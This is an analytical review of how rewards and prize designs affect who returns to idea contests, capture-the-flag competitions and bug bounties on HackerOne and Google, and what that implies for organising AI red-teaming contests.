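The experiment compared three 13-month periods, one before, one during and one after the rewards. Employees earned nothing for submitting an idea. If a client accepted it, each author received points worth about 2.2 per cent of a junior employee's monthly take-home pay. If the client later gave it the highest rating, the author could receive points worth about another 40 per cent of that pay. Employees exchanged the points for consumer goods.

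The reward improved the quality of ideas. A panel of senior executives reviewed each idea and decided whether to share it with the client. The proportion of reviewed ideas that the panel shared rose from 45 to 60 per cent in the rewarded teams and fell from 42 to 34 per cent in the unrewarded teams. The rewarded teams gained about 22 percentage points relative to the others, or 19 to 21 points after Gibbs and colleagues adjusted for other differences. The reward also made ideas 15 to 18 points more likely to be accepted for implementation.

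The share of employees who submitted at least one idea fell in both groups, from 19.5 to 8.3 per cent in the rewarded teams and from 33.6 to 11.2 per cent in the others. Part of the fall may come from the company's staff records, which were less complete for the first period and probably missed people who had submitted nothing. The reward appears to have increased participation only in the sense that participation fell by less in the rewarded teams.

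Gibbs and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that separates people who were unwilling or unable to contribute from those who would have contributed but had no idea to submit. In their notation, f₁ is the share of willing people and f₂(0) is the chance that a willing person submits nothing:

share who submit nothing = (1 − f₁) + f₁ × f₂(0)

If 30 per cent of staff are willing and 60 per cent of those submit nothing, 88 per cent of all staff submit nothing. The same is true if 20 per cent are willing and 40 per cent of those submit nothing. The model distinguishes these cases by how many ideas the other 12 per cent submitted, so its estimate of willingness depends on an assumption about how the number of ideas varies between people.

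The table gives the reward's estimated effects during and after the scheme, relative to the unrewarded teams. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Effect of the reward | During the scheme | After it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff willing to contribute | +18.7 points (6.5 to 30.9) | +25.5 points (4.7 to 46.3) |
| Ideas per willing person | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.01) | −0.16 (−0.41 to 0.09) |
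| Ideas per employee | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Chance that a reviewed idea went to the client | +18.0 points (5.1 to 30.9) | +1.9 points (−37.7 to 41.5) |

More employees submitted ideas during the reward scheme, but each submitted fewer, so the total hardly changed. After the company withdrew the reward, more employees than before the scheme still took part, but the quality of their ideas fell back to its earlier level. Gibbs and colleagues conclude that employees kept submitting ideas but stopped putting extra work into the ones that clients might accept.

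The evidence that the quality gain disappeared is weaker than that conclusion implies. The best estimate is close to zero, but the interval is so wide that the whole gain could have lasted, or quality could have become much worse. The evidence on willingness to contribute is firmer because the interval stays above zero. At the least, there is no sign that withdrawing the reward made people less willing to contribute than they would have been if the company had never offered it.

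HCL's own analysts compared simple averages for the two groups, concluded that the reward had not worked and ended the scheme. The researchers' analysis accounted for differences that existed before the rewards began, and it showed a benefit. After seeing this analysis, HCL introduced a similar scheme for all its staff, with added points for submitting an idea because it also wanted more ideas. Contest organisers who compare two rounds by their overall totals could miss a reward's benefit in the same way.

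### Whether employees had formed a habit

Gibbs and colleagues suggest that employees kept contributing because they had got used to the portal. They also suggest that the rewards might have changed team culture, so that colleagues expected ideas from one another, or shown staff that management valued suggestions. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between these three explanations.

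Employees who joined a team after the rewards ended could help separate habit from team culture, because they couldn't have formed a habit under the rewards but could still have picked up the team's culture. If recruits to the formerly rewarded teams contributed more than recruits to other teams, habit would not be the whole explanation. However, the company supplied staff lists only for April 2010 and July 2011, so the data can't show how many later recruits submitted nothing.

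The timing of the effect could also help show whether habit explains it, since a habit would probably weaken over months without a reward. The estimated effect on willingness was larger after the scheme than during it, which fits poorly with a fading habit, but the intervals around the two estimates overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. Separate estimates for the early and late months would be more informative than one average for all 13.

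The number of ideas also shows little sign of a habit. If the rewards had created a lasting group of regular contributors, the formerly rewarded teams might have submitted more ideas per employee than the others, but they didn't. The finding depends on the model's estimate of how many people were willing, so habit is a plausible but weakly supported guess.

The distinction matters to a sponsor who wants to alternate paid and unpaid contests. If paid rounds form habits, the sponsor could pay generously at first and save money later. But if people continue because colleagues or managers expect it, the same plan could fail in a contest among strangers, who have no team or employer expecting them to take part.

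### How far the results apply to AI contests

Entrants learn that they have done well in different ways in idea contests and vulnerability contests. A judge's taste partly decides which idea wins, so someone who wins no prize may have no evidence of their ability. In many AI contests, attackers soon learn whether an attack has worked. If people return because they feel competent, successful attacks could keep some of them coming back without prize money. But attackers see their failures just as clearly, and about 97 per cent of attempts in the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena failed. Losing could therefore have a weaker or stronger effect than in the experiment by Hofstetter and colleagues.

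Ideas are also much harder to use up than flaws. HCL's unrewarded teams submitted 361 ideas in the first 13 months and 363 in the next, although the company's growth makes the comparison imperfect. Employees were also more likely to contribute the longer they had worked there, by about 1.8 percentage points per year. Their better understanding of the business seems to have mattered more than the possibility, raised by Gibbs and colleagues, that long-serving staff might have already suggested everything they could think of.

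Bringing people back to a vulnerability contest does less good if the target hasn't changed. In the earlier depletion example, the number of flaws found falls from 6.8 in round one to 4.3 in round two even if everybody returns. It would fall to about 2.4 if 50 per cent returned, as under split prizes, and to about 1.8 if 37 per cent returned, as under winner-take-all. Splitting the prize therefore prevents only about 0.6 of the five-flaw drop expected under winner-take-all.

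Attacking a model takes more practice than suggesting a product idea, so returning entrants are more valuable and the case for splitting prizes is stronger. But splitting can reduce what the best attackers earn. Suppose a sponsor divided $40,000 in the same proportions as the ten prizes in the Mexican contest. An attacker equally likely to finish in each of the top five places would expect to win $6,400, compared with $8,000 under winner-take-all. A weaker attacker who finishes between fifth and tenth half the time would expect $800 instead of nothing. If a few attackers find most of the serious flaws, the sponsor could increase overall retention but still lose those few.

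The HCL result is a reason for organisers to be cautious about unpaid practice challenges between paid rounds. People may keep taking part but put less work into each attack, so the number of active accounts could overstate their effort. Contest entrants can also leave much more easily than employees, who already have a salary and a place to submit ideas during the working day.

An organiser could test prize splitting by randomly dividing one round's entrants into two halves, giving each half its own ranking and prize scheme, and recording who enters the next round. Graff Zivin and Lyons kept their two groups separate in this way and told everyone about both schemes. The organiser would need about 225 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 13-percentage-point difference in retention. The first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with 464 participants, was just large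 enough for this, but much too small to compare retention among the best attackers. If the sponsor cared mainly about the top 20, each half would contain about 10 of them, and a 13-point difference would be roughly one person.

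## Who comes back: records of idea contests and hacking competitions

The records of idea sites and hacking competitions cover much longer periods than the two-contest experiment, but they are better evidence of how many people leave than of why they leave.

*The Hidden Pitfall of Innovation Prizes*, a Harvard Business Review article by Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann, reports that 65 per cent of the contributors in an online panel did not come back more than twice, and that most of the others gave up after a few tries. The share who returned at least once could be anywhere from 35 to 100 per cent, because the 65 per cent may include people who came back once or twice.

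The phrase "an online panel" also doesn't identify the site the data came from or how long a period they cover. The period matters because someone who joined a month before the records end has had little time to return. The figure therefore supports only the loose claim that most contributors to one site took part a few times at most.

Hofstetter and colleagues argue that losing a contributor is in one way worse than losing a customer, because a company knows what the customer was worth but can't know how valuable the contributor's future ideas would have been. A sponsor who loses a skilled attacker likewise can't know which flaws that person would have found.

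### Two explanations for Dell's shrinking crowd

In February 2007 the computer maker Dell opened IdeaStorm, a website where anyone who registered could suggest improvements to its products and services and vote on other people's ideas. Dell told users which ideas it would carry out. The site had no rounds, so it resembled a standing bug bounty more than a contest. The number of new ideas was high in the first months, but it soon fell and then levelled off.

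In *Crowdsourcing New Product Ideas over Time* (2013), the marketing professor Barry Bayus found that people who repeatedly posted ideas to Dell were more likely than those who posted only one to propose something the company would implement. Once Dell had implemented one of their ideas, however, they were unlikely to have another implemented.

Roth (2012), in *Crowdsourcing*, gives figures from an earlier draft of Bayus's paper, which used two years of public data. Almost 85 per cent of participants posted only one idea, but repeat contributors supplied most of the ideas. Only 5 per cent of participants had an idea implemented. After Dell accepted an idea, the person who posted it went on to propose less varied ideas that were closer to the accepted ones.

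Bayus attributes this to fixation, a tendency to reuse features of solutions that worked before. The effect was weaker among people who commented on a wide range of other ideas. A related study of inventors in the hard disk industry, *Past Success and Creativity over Time*, starts from a similar prediction, that successful people will produce more new ideas but less divergent ones.

Luck could partly explain why people failed to repeat a success. Dell implemented only about 2 per cent of ideas in the site's first 20 months, so even someone three times as likely as usual to succeed would fail with the next idea about 94 per cent of the time. But luck doesn't as easily explain why the later ideas were more alike.

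Huang, Singh and Srinivasan, in *Crowdsourcing “Blockbuster” Ideas* (2011), studied why people stopped posting on the same site. Their data cover 84 weeks ending in September 2008, shortly before Dell began giving points only for ideas it adopted instead of for every idea. During those weeks, users posted 5,337 product ideas, of which Dell implemented 100, and 4,243 ideas on areas such as service and marketing, of which it implemented 110.

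In their model, each user decides every week whether to post. Posting takes effort, and the user benefits if Dell implements the idea. Users learn how much demand there is for their ideas from votes, and they learn about Dell's costs from which ideas it implements. The researchers estimated which beliefs best explain the behaviour of 490 users. The table below gives the main estimates on the model's scale, with costs as positive numbers.

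| | Users' initial belief | Estimated true value |
|---|---|---|
| Potential of an average idea | 3.56 | 2.81 |
| Cost to Dell of a product idea | 1.17 | 6.00 (fixed as a reference point) |
| Cost to Dell of a service or marketing idea | 1.17 | 5.21 |

In this model, Dell implements an idea if its potential exceeds its cost. Users initially thought an average idea's potential was well above its cost, when it was well below, mainly because they underestimated Dell's costs. The evidence that they also overrated their own ideas, by 0.74, is weaker, because that gap is only about twice its standard error if the errors in the two estimates are independent. However, the model treats all users as present from the first week, which Huang and colleagues say makes users' initial confidence look lower than it was.

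Users learned about their own ability quickly, because one person's ideas tended to have similar potential. In the model, a user can learn almost everything about the average potential of their ideas from the votes on just one. Users would typically need to see about 11 ideas of the same kind implemented before their belief about costs moved halfway from where it started to the true figure. Both speeds depend partly on how uncertain users were at the start, which the researchers assumed rather than estimated.

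What users learned strongly affected whether they posted. In the estimates for product ideas, a user certain of success would have about a 28 per cent chance of posting in a given week, compared with less than 1 per cent for a user certain of rejection. People with unpopular ideas therefore dropped out while those with popular ideas stayed, and average quality rose as the number of ideas fell. The journal version, *Crowdsourcing New Product Ideas Under Consumer Learning* (2014), concludes that the decline in ideas was a sign of efficiency rather than failure. *The study of customer involved service innovation under the crowdsourcing* applied a similar model to Starbucks's idea site and found the same two mistakes among new users.

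Huang and colleagues also cite a rise in the share of ideas that Dell implemented. But they use a cumulative rate, which can rise just because a company takes time to implement ideas. Suppose users post 1,000 ideas in the first six months and 500 in the next six, and Dell always implements 2 per cent of ideas six months after they appear. The cumulative rate would rise from zero after six months to 1.3 per cent after a year, even though the ideas had not improved. Dell implemented its first service or marketing idea in week 7 and its first product idea in week 11, so this delay probably explains some of the early rise.

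The study also left out everyone who had posted only once. If Bayus's 85 per cent figure applied to the same period, this removed most of the site's users. Some may have left because their one idea got few votes, but others may have had only one idea.

The two studies are consistent with each other about who leaves. In Bayus's data, repeat contributors do better than people with a single idea, as would be expected if weaker contributors dropped out. The studies differ about those who stay. Huang and colleagues assume that a person's average potential never changes, so their model can't represent a successful contributor who runs out of fresh ideas. Bayus sees running out of fresh ideas as the main danger of relying on experienced people.

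### When departures help a sponsor

Attrition raises the average skill of a contest's participants if the weaker ones leave. Suppose 100 skilled attackers find one new flaw each and 900 others find 0.1 each, for a total of 190. If 600 of the less skilled leave, the remaining 400 people find 130 flaws, and the average rises from 0.19 to about 0.33 per person. If 60 per cent of each group leaves instead, the remaining 400 find only 76, and the average stays at 0.19. Retention is 40 per cent in both cases, so a sponsor needs to know which participants left as well as how many.

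Even with the filter, the contest loses 60 flaws. Dell could accept a similar loss because its staff had to review every idea, so fewer weak ideas meant less work. A red-teaming contest with automated judges saves much less work when weak entrants leave. If its sponsor wants as many distinct flaws as possible, those entrants may be worth keeping.

The filter can also remove people too early. In the model of IdeaStorm, users discover how good they are but never get better. An attacker who fails throughout a first contest may just need practice, and clear feedback could drive them away before they improve. Huang and colleagues simulated an extra reward for implemented ideas during the site's first four weeks. In the simulation, people posted more and so discovered their ability sooner, which raised average quality faster. That would be useful if ability were fixed, but it could also lead people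 who are still learning to leave before they improve.

If Bayus's finding applied to AI contests, the skilled attackers who stayed would increasingly submit variations on attacks that had already worked. Their success rate could remain high while the share of new flaws fell. Bayus suggests that short sessions on a set topic, which Dell called Storm Sessions, might reduce fixation. New scenarios in each round could do the same for attackers if the old templates stopped working.

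Large prizes may make fixation worse. In a summary of research on employees who repeatedly submit ideas, the Rotterdam School of Management warns that a big win can disrupt their later work. It recommends smaller differences between rewards, and suggests that companies keeping large differences pair their star performers with teams.

### How competitions can grow despite turnover

Capture-the-flag competitions have grown over two decades. Teams earn points by attacking deliberately vulnerable programs to obtain hidden pieces of information called flags. Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026), in *Poster*, describe the changes they have seen with ENOFLAG, a team at the Technical University of Berlin that has entered more than 200 competitions.

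In 2006, a competition typically attracted 20 to 25 teams. In 2014, the organisers of iCTF, then the largest competition in which teams attacked one another's systems, still described hosting more than 100 teams as a challenge. Several hundred teams is now normal. Schneider and colleagues attribute the growth to a steep rise in the number of active teams and to cloud computing, which removed limits on hardware and bandwidth. Berlin had no team before that year's competition and now has several.

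Organisers of capture-the-flag competitions also prepare the vulnerable programs themselves, so they can include easy puzzles every time. An AI developer has much less control over the supply of flaws in its models, and would prefer to have none. These competitions are therefore evidence that people will keep entering security contests, but they can't show whether entrants would keep finding new flaws in a real system.

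Even the evidence on entry is limited, because the total can grow while many teams leave. Growth from 25 teams to, say, 300 over 20 years is about 13 per cent a year. If half of all teams left each year, a competition with 100 teams would need 63 new ones to reach 113 the next year. After five years, fewer than one of the original 25 teams would remain on average. Schneider and colleagues don't report how many teams return, so the true rate of loss could be much lower.

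Turnover within teams makes it harder to measure who comes back. ENOFLAG has competed under the same name for 20 years, but its membership has changed several times. New students arrive each semester, and former members rejoin for popular competitions. In a count of returning teams, ENOFLAG would appear as one returning participant even if its most skilled members had left.

The team attributes its survival to weekly meetings, regular communication and occasional social events. It welcomes beginners and cares more about learning than about prizes. A university also supplies it with new students every year, which a company running a public contest can't count on.

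Schneider and colleagues worry that AI could discourage future participants. AI agents can now solve puzzles fast enough to win some competitions, so teams without them have little chance. Students may lose interest if winning depends on who can spend the most on AI. AI red-teaming contests could face a similar problem if entrants with expensive automated tools take most of the prizes.

### Following individuals from contest to contest

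Wang, Javadi Khasraghi and Schneider, in *What Sustains Individuals’ Participation in Crowdsourcing Contests?* (2019), followed 875 people across 23 Kaggle contests between April 2015 and August 2016 and measured how many days passed between each person's entries. The gap was related to the size of the prize, the length of the contest, the number of competitors, the person's previous result and how long they had been registered. It wasn't related to the size of their previous team or the votes they had received for sharing solutions.

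The sample included only people who had entered at least two of the contests, so the study provides evidence on how soon returning entrants came back, but not on what share of all entrants returned. A larger prize might, for instance, persuade many first-time entrants to try again without changing how soon regular entrants return.

Individual records are also hard to interpret, because people who return differ from those who leave. Suppose 100 people find two flaws each in their first contest and another 100 find none. If 80 of the successful group and 20 of the others return, and everyone performs as before, the average rises from 1 flaw per person to 1.6. An organiser might wrongly conclude that experience had made people 60 per cent more productive.

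Comparing each returning person with their own earlier results removes this error but can introduce another. Some people do well in their first contest through luck, and that success may encourage them to return. Their results would tend to fall in the second contest even if their skill stayed the same, which could hide a benefit from practice.

An organiser with more applicants than places could avoid both errors by choosing entrants for one round by lottery and inviting every applicant to the next. If the applicants who won places then found more new flaws in total than an equal number who missed out, taking part in the earlier round would be the likely cause. People who declined the second invitation would have to be counted as finding nothing, because leaving them out would again limit the comparison to those who chose to return. The comparison would measure the combined effect of experience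 on skill and willingness to return, which a sponsor planning another round needs to know.

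## How discoveries and researchers change over the life of a bug bounty

Bug bounties pay for flaws in real products, so they resemble AI red-teaming more than idea sites and puzzle competitions do. Many have also run for years. Most of the public data on bug bounties come from HackerOne, a company that hosts them for other organisations.

### The surge after launch

Maillart and colleagues collected the date and amount of each reward in 35 public HackerOne programmes, from the platform's start in December 2013 to February 2016. The study leaves out another 45 public programmes that did not disclose details of their rewards, as well as private programmes, which researchers can join only by invitation.

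In most programmes, discoveries peaked within weeks of launch and then declined. To find the typical pattern, the researchers put all 35 programmes on a common scale and took the median at each age. This curve fitted the medians fairly well:

discoveries in week t ≈ discoveries in week 1 × t^(−0.4)

By week 10 the discovery rate is about 40 per cent of the first week's, and by week 52 it is about 21 per cent. The decline then slows, and the rate reaches an eighth of its starting level about three and a half years after the start. A programme that followed the curve exactly would produce about 55 per cent as many discoveries in its second year as in its first. The paper gives the uncertainty in the exponent as 0.04. If that is one standard error, the plausible range for week 52 is 15 to 28 per cent.

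Maillart and colleagues write that the initial peak accounts for the majority of discoveries, but on their curve only about a third of the first year's discoveries fall in the first ten weeks. Some programmes did not peak at launch. Twitter's discovery rate was almost constant, and activity at the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch. Maillart and colleagues suggest that publicity or changes to the programmes might explain these exceptions, but they did not have the information to check.

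A later study, Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, appears to contradict the curve. It used data from 212 programmes on HackerOne and 99 on its rival Bugcrowd, collected in December 2018 and January 2019. Walshe and Simpson plotted the cumulative reports of six programmes and concluded that flaws arrive at a fairly constant rate after an initial burst. That burst could be large, as when the delivery company Postmates paid for 75 flaws in its programme's first week. The average HackerOne programme received 156 valid reports in a year.

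The two findings differ less than they appear to. On the curve, the discovery rate falls by 79 per cent between the first week and the end of the first year, but by only 24 per cent during the second year and 15 per cent during the third. A chart of cumulative discoveries would therefore look nearly straight after the first few months, and Walshe and Simpson do not report fitting a trend to theirs. The findings differ more over longer periods, since on the curve the rate roughly halves between the first and fifth anniversaries. A company that keeps adding products to its programme might hold its rate steady while one with a fixed target does not, but neither study measured this.

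Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used better data, drawing more than 3,800 observations from HackerOne's own records of how many valid reports each programme received each month from August 2014 to January 2020. After they adjusted for differences such as industry and revenue, older programmes received fewer valid reports. *Hacking for Good – A Summation*, a student's summary of the paper, gives the median as four valid reports a month and says that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer a month than those at the 25th.

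Ng worked for HackerOne, which needs to convince customers that old programmes still have value, so bias is unlikely to explain the finding that these programmes receive fewer reports. Sridhar and Ng suggest that a programme can soften the decline by opening more of its code to researchers. They had no data on how much code each programme covered, so they could not test this.

### What a falling count leaves open

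Reward records show when someone found a bug but not how long anyone searched, so they can't be used to tell whether discoveries slow because fewer bugs remain or because researchers have turned their attention elsewhere.

The company may also have learned to write safer code. Each update would then bring fewer new bugs, and the count would fall even if researchers searched as hard as before. The count could also stay steady while researchers search less, if the company keeps adding new products.

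Mercado Libre, a Latin American online marketplace, tracked both its researchers and their reports. HackerOne's *Mercado Libre’s Journey to a Public Bug Bounty Program* contains the company's own account of six years of private programmes. The average number of weekly reports stayed the same for three years, but only while the company kept adding targets, running promotions and changing how many people it invited. Hacking events raised the average by about half in the months they took place, but it then returned to normal.

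Between 2019 and 2023, the number of reports Mercado Libre's bug bounty received each year doubled, while the number of active researchers and the range of systems they could test both grew about tenfold. Reports per active researcher therefore fell by about 80 per cent. The fall could mean that flaws had become harder to find or that the newer researchers put in less time.

### Why a researcher might move on

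Maillart and colleagues explain the decline with a model of one researcher working on one programme. After each find, the researcher has a fixed chance, β, of making another. Rewards can also rise by a factor, Λ, with each find. The figures below are for a researcher who has already found one bug worth $500, with β at 0.6 and rewards that rise by 20 per cent each time.

| Next finds | Chance of reaching it | Reward | Expected reward |
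|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 60% | $600 | $360 |
| Third | 36% | $720 | $259 |
| Fourth | 22% | $864 | $187 |

Rewards rise too slowly to make up for the falling chance of each further find. To keep the expected reward constant, the sponsor would have to raise the payment by two-thirds with every find. The researcher therefore gains by moving to a newly launched programme, where the first find is easy.

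Maillart and colleagues then estimated how chances and rewards changed in practice. Within one programme, the frequency of a researcher's k-th find fell as k^(−1.85), while cumulative reward rose as k^1.40. Across all programmes together, the frequency fell only as k^(−1.05), and cumulative reward rose as k^1.24. They multiplied frequency by cumulative reward to get an expected payoff.

| Change from first find to tenth | Within one programme | Across all programmes |
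|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Falls 71-fold | Falls 11-fold |
| Cumulative reward | Rises 25-fold | Rises 17-fold |
| Expected payoff | Falls by about 65% | Rises by about 55% |

On this measure, searching many programmes is better than searching one deeply. But the measure is a poor guide to whether someone should stay, because it counts money they have already earned and uses their chances at the start rather than their current ones. In the model, a person who has just made a third find still has a 60 per cent chance of a fourth, which would pay more than the third. They have no reason to leave unless the next bug also takes longer to find, and the study had no data on how long bugs took to find.

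The records suggest that people with many finds are especially likely to make another. Among the more productive researchers, the share with more than x finds in a programme fell as x^(−1.63). At that rate, about a third of those with more than five finds would exceed ten, and about a third of those would exceed 20. If everyone had the same chance, β, of making another find, and a third of people got from five to ten, only about a tenth of those who reached ten would get to 20, since that takes ten more finds instead of five.

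Differences between people could produce this pattern even if no individual's chance of another find changes. Suppose 90 casual researchers each have a 0.3 chance of another find after every success, and 10 dedicated ones each have a 0.9 chance. The average chance is 0.36 at first, but about 0.88 among those who have made five more finds, because nearly all the casual researchers have stopped.

The records are therefore at least as consistent with researchers differing in skill or persistence as with each researcher running out of ideas. Maillart and colleagues also argue that any one researcher can find only a limited number of bugs in a programme. Their evidence is an upper limit in the data, which the paper gives as about 40 bounties in its text and about 400 in a figure caption.

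### Whether new programmes take reports from old ones

If researchers move to new programmes, existing ones should receive fewer reports when others launch. Maillart and colleagues tested this with 1,212 monthly report counts. In the analysis that compared each programme with its own average, each additional launch in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports for a brand-new programme. The estimated loss shrank to about 0.3 reports for a year-old programme and disappeared at about 16 months.

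The researchers had expected older programmes to lose more. They suggest that the result may reflect their use of the number of reports instead of percentages. A 10 per cent loss is 1.2 reports for a programme that receives 12 a month, but only 0.3 for one that receives three. Old programmes could therefore lose as large a share of their reports as young ones while losing fewer of them. The test also used totals for each programme, so it could not show whether the people who stopped reporting to one had started reporting to another.

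Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect of new programmes on the number of reports existing ones receive. They criticise the earlier test because companies may launch bounties when they see existing ones receiving many reports. This alone would make launches coincide with high report counts, hiding any loss caused by new programmes. But if companies took a few months to act, their launches could coincide with the decline after a busy period, and new programmes would appear to have caused it.

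To get around this problem, Sridhar and Ng used large public data breaches, which might prompt companies to start bounties. If breaches affect reports to existing programmes only by prompting these launches, any resulting change in reports must come from the new programmes. But a famous breach might also lead researchers to spend more time looking for bugs.

The studies cover different periods, which may explain part of their disagreement. Walshe and Simpson report that HackerOne grew from 82 listed programmes in 2015 to 212 in early 2019, while valid reports rose from about 400 a month to more than 2,500. The average programme thus went from about five reports a month to about 12, so in the later years a new programme may have drawn fewer reports away from existing ones. Sridhar and Ng also included private programmes, whose invited researchers may be less likely to leave. Because the studies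 differ in method, period and type of programme, it is hard to say which difference matters most.

Pay seems to explain little of the movement in either study. Maillart found weak evidence that old programmes received slightly fewer reports when new ones paid more. Sridhar and Ng estimated that raising rewards by 10 per cent would bring the median programme only 1 to 2 per cent more valid reports (a supply elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2). Fresh targets may therefore attract people more than better pay does. However, a programme's rewards also reflect how hard its bugs are to find, so Google's later decision to raise its rewards gives a more direct test.

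### A few regulars and many one-time contributors

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 bugs, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190. In both programmes, most people who earned a reward earned only one. Softpedia's *Bug Bounty Programs Are More Cost Effective than Hiring Full Time Researchers* quotes the study as finding that repeat and first-time participants played similar roles in Chrome's programme.

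These findings are compatible. If 100 people find one bug each and 20 find six each, five-sixths of the participants earn only one reward. But of the 220 bugs, 120 are a participant's first and 100 are repeat finds. A programme like this depends on a steady supply of newcomers and a few regulars.

*An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015) covers HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform that closed in 2016. Both communities were still growing, HackerOne by about 75 contributors a month. According to Walshe and Simpson's summary, more than half of all contributors had submitted only one report, while the top 100 averaged 147 each. Many organisations on HackerOne were nevertheless receiving fewer reports over time, so a platform can keep attracting people while individual programmes on it decline.

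By early 2019, HackerOne's top 100 researchers had submitted about 40,700 of nearly 72,000 reports, or 57 per cent, and the top five had submitted almost 10 per cent. Sridhar and Ng cite a less extreme figure, with the top 7 per cent of researchers supplying nearly 40 per cent of valid reports. Ruohonen and Allodi (2018), in *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, found a large productivity gap between researchers on another platform, Open Bug Bounty. They thought differences in knowledge and the use of automated tools probably explained it.

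Platform-wide totals may exaggerate how much any one programme depends on its most productive researchers. Bugcrowd's top ten researchers had contributed to an average of 118 programmes each. A researcher with 400 finds spread evenly over that many programmes would have made only three or four in each. In the most recent comparable data, which Wang and colleagues obtained from Google, 487 researchers found 957 distinct bugs in the company's main programme in 2023 and 2024, or about two each. Luna and colleagues (2019) also measured researchers' productivity, but Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies in this field could provide little evidence about causes because they were only observational.

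The studies draw different lessons from this mixture. Campus Technology's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (2015) reports that an earlier study of Wooyun concluded that the community as a whole matters more than a few experts. Maillart and colleagues go further and advise sponsors to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well. They reason that each person has particular skills and habits, and that once these have exposed all the bugs they can, someone different will find more.

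Their main statistical support is that a programme with twice as many researchers typically had 2.14 times as many bugs. But this compares different programmes. A company with a large, popular product probably has more bugs to find and also attracts more people, so the comparison can't show what would happen if one company doubled its number of researchers. If the relationship did hold within a programme, a tenfold increase in researchers would have multiplied Mercado Libre's reports by about 12.6, but they only doubled.

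Mercado Libre also reports retention rates for its researchers, which the larger studies do not. Its year-on-year retention rate was 20.59 per cent in 2020 and 34.57 per cent in 2023. The company also says it lost a steady 65 per cent of its researchers each year from 2020. That matches the 2023 retention rate but not the 2020 one, so the company may have calculated losses and retention differently.

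Three-year retention rose from 9.26 to 16.5 per cent. If everyone had an independent 34.57 per cent chance of returning each year, about 12 per cent would remain after two more years and 4 per cent after three. The higher actual figure suggests that people who have returned once are more likely than others to return again. These numbers cover a single programme that chose whom to invite. Even so, Mercado Libre had the same number of active researchers in two consecutive years despite higher payments and more invitations, and it opened the programme to the public to find new ones.

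### How much carries over to AI models

AI developers replace their models every few months, which might restart the launch surge each time. If a developer launched a new model every 13 weeks and discoveries followed Maillart's curve after each launch, it would receive about 62 per cent more discoveries in a year than from a single launch. This assumes every new model has as many easy flaws as the one before, which is unlikely if the developer has trained it to resist earlier attacks. Frequent launches might also compete for the same people, and in Maillart's data the youngest programmes lost the most reports when other programmes launched.

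Between launches, discoveries could also decline differently in AI bounties than in software bounties. A company that runs a software bounty usually fixes each reported bug and doesn't pay for duplicates, so the supply of rewarded finds shrinks one bug at a time. AI developers usually retrain the model rather than fix flaws individually. Retraining can block many related attacks at once but leave some variants working. If the model isn't changed, an attack can work for months after someone reports it, and the number of discoveries falls only if the organiser excludes repeats. Discoveries would then drop in steps when the developer updates its safeguards, so a smooth curve based on software bounties would forecast them badly.

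Maillart and colleagues distinguish researchers who know one company's products well from those who specialise in one type of flaw that appears in many products. The second group has more reason to move between programmes. In AI red-teaming, someone with a jailbreak technique that works on many models can reuse it in different contests, while someone who has spent weeks learning how one agent uses its tools loses much of that advantage when the developer replaces the system. An organiser who wants researchers who know one system well to return could keep some of the tools and scenarios while changing the model.

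The uneven distribution of finds among researchers is more likely to carry over to prize contests, because it appears on very different platforms and doesn't depend on how companies repair flaws. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena also depended heavily on a few skilled participants. Retention is harder to predict, because Mercado Libre's researchers could return on any day of the year, whereas people who are busy during a contest's few weeks miss the whole round.

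All these records also come from before AI tools changed bug hunting. Wang and colleagues ended their main dataset in December 2024 partly to avoid that change. Walshe and Simpson attribute some of the launch surge to researchers who run automated scanners for common bugs. If automated attackers can now find a new model's easy flaws within hours, the surge could end before most human entrants start. Those who come back would then face mainly hard flaws from the first day.

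## What happened when Google raised its rewards

In July 2024, when Google's main bug bounty was well into its second decade, Google security engineers Sam Erb and Krzysztof Kotowicz wrote that bugs were taking much longer to find because the company's systems had become more secure. They announced higher rewards in response, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*. Wang and colleagues then used Google's internal records to study the effects of the higher rewards.

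### The new rewards and the data

Rewards in the programme had changed little since 2013. The table shows some of the maximum rewards Google posted before and after the increase.

| Type of flaw | Most sensitive products, before | Most sensitive products, after | Ordinary products, before | Ordinary products, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on Google's servers | $31,337 | $101,010 | $31,337 | $75,000 |
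| Unrestricted access to files or a database | $13,337 | $75,000 | $13,337 | $50,000 |
| Running code in a victim's browser or device | $7,500 | $20,000 | $3,133.70 | $10,000 |

The top reward rose by a little over 200 per cent, and some others rose by more. Google advertised an increase of "up to 5x" because it also began paying 1.5 times the usual amount for exceptionally good reports, which raised the maximum to $151,515. Rewards for the lowest-priority products stayed almost the same.

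The data run from January 2023 to December 2024, with 18 months before the increase and six from July onwards. They cover the 957 distinct bugs from 487 researchers mentioned earlier, but not those from live hacking events or special grants. In October 2024 Google moved its Cloud products, which it sells to businesses, into a separate programme with similar rewards. Wang and colleagues counted the two programmes together so that the targets stayed the same throughout.

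Two Google programmes whose rewards had hardly changed since 2022 served as a comparison. One covers ways of abusing Google's products and the other covers its open-source software. Together they received 367 bugs from 199 researchers, few of whom also took part in the main programme.

### Whether the total rose

The main programme received an average of 12.9 more bugs a month after Google raised its rewards, an increase of about 37 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 22.0, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But an existing upward trend could also produce a difference this large. If the monthly count had risen by one every month throughout the two years, the last six months would have averaged 12 more bugs than the first 18, even if the higher rewards had no effect.

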